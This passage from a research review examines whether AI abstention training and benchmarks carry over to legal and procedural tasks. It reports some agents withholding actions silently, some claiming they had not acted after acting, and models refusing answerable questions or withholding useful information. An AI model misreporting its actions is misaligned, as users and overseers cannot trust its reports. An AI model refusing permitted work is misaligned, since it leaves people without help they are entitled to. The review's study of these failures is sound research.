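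Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two small open models on 19,200 factual questions from Natural Questions. The model answered each question several times, and its score depended on whether any of those answers was right:

- If at least one was right, each right answer earned 1 point, and each wrong answer or abstention lost 1.
- If none was right, each abstention earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1.

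A simpler scheme, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, sometimes led a model to abstain on every question. The model then stopped learning because all its responses received the same score. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a first stage of training in which half of the questions gave no credit for abstaining.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The selective risk is calculated from the published rates.

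| Question set | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Selective risk, before | Selective risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (used in training) | 38.7% | 42.7% | 55.3% | 16.7% | 59% | 28% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 71.6% | 67.9% | 27.1% | 8.6% | 27% | 11% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8% | 57.7% | 43.9% | 9.5% | 44% | 14% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 81.7% | 80.0% | 18.0% | 10.9% | 18% | 12% |

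Llama's wrong answers fell sharply on all three unfamiliar sets, with few right answers lost. The other model, Qwen2.5 7B, improved less. Its wrong answers fell from 35.0 to 21.8 percent in biomedicine, but only from 11.1 to 10.5 percent on the science questions. Even Llama's selective risk stayed above the deposit example's 10 percent limit on every set.

All these questions have answers, so the results concern facts that a model doesn't know. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied questions that have no answer as asked. They used TimeQA, a dataset of questions about facts at a particular time, each with a passage of text. When asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, although she had no husband in those years.

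Zhou and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on worked examples and then rewarded it for good responses. It gave the exact expected response more often than GPT-4o, by 3.5 percentage points on the easier questions and 5.8 on the harder ones. They then took the version trained on the easier questions and tested it on a different collection, SQuAD, which included 1,531 questions that the accompanying passages don't answer. The model declined to answer 1,266 of these before training and 11 afterward.

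The untrained model also declined 1,047 questions that did have answers, so the drop mostly shows that training removed a habit of declining indiscriminately. A larger model with 7 billion parameters, trained only to imitate reference answers, did carry some abstention over to SQuAD. Its correct refusals rose from 193 to 1,062, but its unnecessary refusals also rose, from 19 to 330.

The reward probably explains part of the contrast with KARL. Zhou and colleagues awarded up to 2 points for a right answer and 1 for a correct abstention, and they did not penalize wrong answers. Only 12.4 percent of the easier training questions were unanswerable, so the model had little to gain from abstaining. When the researchers raised that share to half, the model abstained on every question. The experiment shows that this kind of training can fail to carry over, but not that all training does.

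In the closest test in law, confidence training helped much less on legal tasks than on medical questions. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models' confidence on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, then testing them on other subjects. On medical questions, two ranking scores rose from 67 to 75 percent and from 66 to 80 percent. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, one rose from 55 to 58 percent and the other fell from 70 to 66 percent.

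### One skill or several

A benchmark that covers several kinds of gap can show whether models that handle one kind well also handle the others. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for agents with tools. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version but refuse or ask about the other, which has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail or a tool that fails. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

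The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5 percent of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4 percent. On average, models carried out 81 percent of the tasks they should have done but correctly abstained on only 59 percent of the tasks they should not have done. For a typical model, success on one version of a task was almost unrelated to success on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. A high task completion score is therefore poor evidence that an agent will abstain when it should.

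Liu and colleagues also published separate results for eight kinds of problem, so different forms of abstention can be compared. The correlations below are across the 17 models and include only pairs in which the model completed the ordinary version.

| Abstaining when... | and when... | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| a detail is missing | the agent lacks a necessary tool | 0.69 |
| the instructions conflict | the evidence conflicts | 0.69 |
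| a detail is missing | a tool fails during the task | 0.06 |

Each kind had only 30 to 39 pairs, so the correlations are rough, but they seem to fit several partly related skills better than a single one. Opus 4.7, for example, abstained every time it lacked a necessary tool but only about half the time when the evidence conflicted. So its score for missing tools would be a poor guide to how it handles two official pages that give different deadlines.

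The wording of a test can affect the result as much as the model's skill does. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports tests of 12 versions of open models that were given a confidence threshold for answering. Adding one line that named the reply to use for abstaining and restricted the format raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question would have achieved little with these models. A high abstention rate may disappear when a developer moves the model from a test prompt to a benefits form.

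Some models also fail to use information about their own abilities. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured the accuracy of 16 mostly open models in eight subjects, then gave them tasks that drew on their weak subjects. The models attempted the weak part and got it wrong 60.0 percent of the time. Showing them their scores left the rate nearly unchanged at 60.5 percent, and telling them to act on the scores reduced it to 51.4 percent.

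When an outside system, rather than the model, decided which tasks to hand to someone else, based on the model's weak subjects, the rate fell to 14.3 percent. Part of that drop is automatic, because a task that is handed over can't count as the model's failure. In addition, 39 percent of the handovers were unnecessary. The system also needs the model's accuracy scores for each subject. An agency could collect these for housing law in general, but not for a city where the agent has never worked.

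### Knowing the subject but not the local rule

A model may answer general questions about tenancy law well and still get a case wrong because it depends on a particular ordinance. In the customs test, GPT-5 often got the six international digits of a product code right but the American digits wrong. General abstention training might not help with such errors, because the model's confidence in the broader subject is justified.

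The method in KARL could even make this worse. It treats a question as one the model can answer if any of the model's attempts is right. This works for obscure names, which are hard to guess, but a deposit deadline has only a few plausible values. A model that guesses at random among five values will be right at least once in eight attempts 83 percent of the time, and the training will then penalize it for abstaining. A developer training on local rules would need a stricter test, such as requiring most of the attempts to agree with the statute.

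An agent that looks up a rule doesn't have to guess it, but may then rely on a source that doesn't support its next step. Taranukhin and Shwartz say a claim has "legal warrant" when its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the case, is current and has the legal force that the answer attributes to it.

One example concerns the deadline for bankruptcy appeals. A user asks whether the deadline is jurisdictional, meaning that the court has no power to hear a late appeal. An answer of "yes" that cites the rule setting the deadline has a real and relevant source. But the rule's text doesn't settle whether the deadline is jurisdictional, which depends on a statute and on court decisions. A model trained to abstain when it lacks information might still answer, because it has a relevant rule to cite.

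Taranukhin and Shwartz propose stress tests for such failures, including these:

- **A false premise.** The user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. She joined the majority, so the system should correct the user.
- **A changed law.** The user asks whether an abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still controls federal constitutional challenges. The Supreme Court has overruled that case, so the system should say no and add that state law may differ.
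- **A rule from another jurisdiction.** The system should base its answer on local law or limit what it claims.
- **An omitted exception.** The search returns the general rule but not the exception that controls the case. The system should avoid a broad answer and warn that its sources may be incomplete.

To try out the scoring, the researchers wrote three answers to each of six questions: one that applied a default rule, one that refused, and one that gave only what the law supported. All 18 answers were on topic and none relied on an invented source, but the researchers labelled only 7 as adequate. All six refusals failed because each withheld useful information that the system could safely have given.

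These are handwritten answers to questions chosen to expose the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how often real models fail. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their approach would be less urgent if it rarely changed how real systems rank. Comparing those rankings would also give good evidence on whether general results carry over, since the objection would be much weaker if the models that abstain best on general questions also did best on legal warrant.

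### Facts that users don't know they need

General tests usually come from people who know which facts matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that legal benchmarks share this weakness because an expert has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. Their scores measure how a model performs after somebody has done part of a lawyer's job. But many people have no lawyer to do this. About three quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer, and 98 percent of tenants in New York eviction cases had none in 2013.

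The paper cites a survey in which federal judges and court clerks reported that such people often leave out important information or bury it in a long story. It also cites an experiment in which lay people and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts. The lay people reported the legally relevant details less effectively, though there were exceptions in both groups.

In the paper's own experiment, three small, older models generally got fewer of 100 law exam questions right after typing errors or irrelevant descriptions of scenery were added. The experiment did not remove any facts, so it does not show how models respond to an incomplete story.

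An agent that doesn't know a rule may also fail to notice that a fact is missing. A Colorado tenant may not know that the deadline can depend on when they returned the key, and an agent that doesn't know the Colorado rule can't tell that this date is missing. *AgentAbstain* changes only one thing in each task, so its scores may overstate how well an agent handles a case where the rule and a fact are both missing.

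The paper warns that better models might mainly help people with lawyers. Its evidence includes the fall in abstention among the reasoning models tested in *AbstentionBench*, but newer models have since overtaken those. A model that asks good questions might instead help lay users most, because they have no lawyer to draw out the facts. The large improvement on HiL-Bench makes this more plausible.

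### What a useful deferral contains

A tenant who asks an agent about a deadline gains little from the reply "I can't determine this." It would be more useful for the agent to say that the deadline depends on when the tenant returned the key, and ask for that date. Most benchmarks would score the two replies equally. AA-Omniscience marks both as not attempted, and *AgentAbstain* accepts either a refusal or a question.

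*AgentAbstain* requires the agent to say that it has stopped. In 17.8 percent of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent withheld the action but didn't say so. A tenant using such an agent could easily believe it had filed their claim. In another 2.6 percent, the agent took the action and then told the user it had not, or had refused. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about a tenth of the tasks that involved changing something, such as making a bank transfer.

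Taranukhin and Shwartz would score six acts separately: answering, narrowing the answer, asking questions, warning, abstaining and correcting a false premise. A response could earn credit for several at once. A response that stated an unsupported deadline as settled law would get zero for this part of the score, no matter how good its questions were.

Training can improve what a model says when it defers, as well as how often it defers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to follow a refusal with a clarification. Its refusals and clarifications improved in most of eight subject areas, while its accuracy on answerable questions stayed about the same or rose slightly. Its accuracy fell slightly on general knowledge questions.

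In many procedures, an agent that has identified a missing fact must also work out who knows it. For example, a tenant knows when they returned the key and the landlord knows what the repairs cost, but neither is likely to know whether the city has amended its ordinance. HiL-Bench doesn't test this skill, because its agents have a single helper who knows everything.

### Which rules an automatic check can cover

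A developer who doubts that a model will recognize its own limits can add fixed checks, such as a program that counts the days since a tenant moved out, but someone must decide which rules a program can check. Taranukhin and Shwartz's bankruptcy example shows that some legal steps require interpretation even when the text is available. An agent working under new rules would have to distinguish these steps from mechanical ones by itself.

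*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can tell which parts of a rule a program can check and which require judgment. For example, a rule may require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgment. If the developer leaves that decision to a program too, the program may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict.

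Rhodes gave four models from three companies 832 such conditions and asked which ones a fixed procedure could settle. Some were deliberately clear, and others came from the European Union's AI Act, guidance from the American brokerage regulator FINRA, and the rules of a deployed credit agent. Agreement between pairs of models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear conditions but 0.20 to 0.50 on the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA. Llama 3.1 classified 145 of those 231 as ones a fixed procedure could settle, and GPT-4o only 41.

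No model was consistently more cautious than the others. GPT-4o wrongly called 1 percent of the conditions that needed judgment checkable in the two regulatory texts, but 71 percent in the credit agent's rules, more than any of the other three models. Those rules often mention named data fields, which makes them look mechanical. One forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it, but a program that reads the consent field can check only what the agent recorded.

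Requiring all four models to agree worked well on the regulatory texts, where 97 percent of the conditions they approved were checkable. For the credit agent, 83 percent of the approved conditions were checkable, compared with 67 percent of all 73 conditions. Rhodes then had a model write each check, and rejected checks that relied on fields the agent could fill in or that gave different results when the record was reworded. This reduced wrongly approved conditions from 7 to 3, but it also reduced total approvals from 41 to 20.

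The exact rates are uncertain because a model assigned most of the reference labels for the regulatory texts, and 20 of the credit agent's 24 "judgment" conditions also included something a program could check. But the low agreement between models doesn't depend on those labels, and it also appeared on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted. Rhodes did not test whether models know the rules or recognize unfamiliar ones, but the study shows that a related kind of self-assessment can look almost perfect on clear examples and still be unreliable on real regulations.

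### How each side can answer

People who expect general skills to carry over can reply that many of these failures come from how developers use models. With SPEC's checklist, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 deferred on most of the incomplete unemployment claims. Liu and colleagues found that, when the problem appeared during a task, 74 percent of failures to abstain came after a tool's output had already shown it to the agent. If models often detect a problem but continue anyway, training them to act on it might help in any jurisdiction.

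An agent doesn't need to sense that a rule is unfamiliar if it always looks the rule up. The habit of checking a rule's jurisdiction, date and exceptions could carry over to procedural work even if a model's confidence does not. This may be the best argument for transfer, because the habit also helps with outdated rules.

Skeptics can answer that someone had already collected the law and guidance behind SPEC's checklist, and that a habit of looking things up won't help an agent that stops its search too early, at state law. Methods for estimating an agent's confidence also depended on local knowledge, since they could rank unfamiliar tasks sensibly but badly misjudged how many would succeed.

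The two positions are partly compatible. KARL is fairly good evidence that a model that abstains when it doesn't know a fact can also do so in a new subject. The evidence that abstention carries over from one kind of gap, such as an unknown fact, to another is much weaker, and an unfamiliar procedure often contains several kinds.

To test this directly, researchers could give the same models a general abstention benchmark and pairs of procedural cases, where one version of each case includes a necessary rule or fact and the other omits it. They would need about 29 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results at the usual significance level. They would also have to keep the instructions about abstaining constant, or a correlation might only show which models respond to the same wording.
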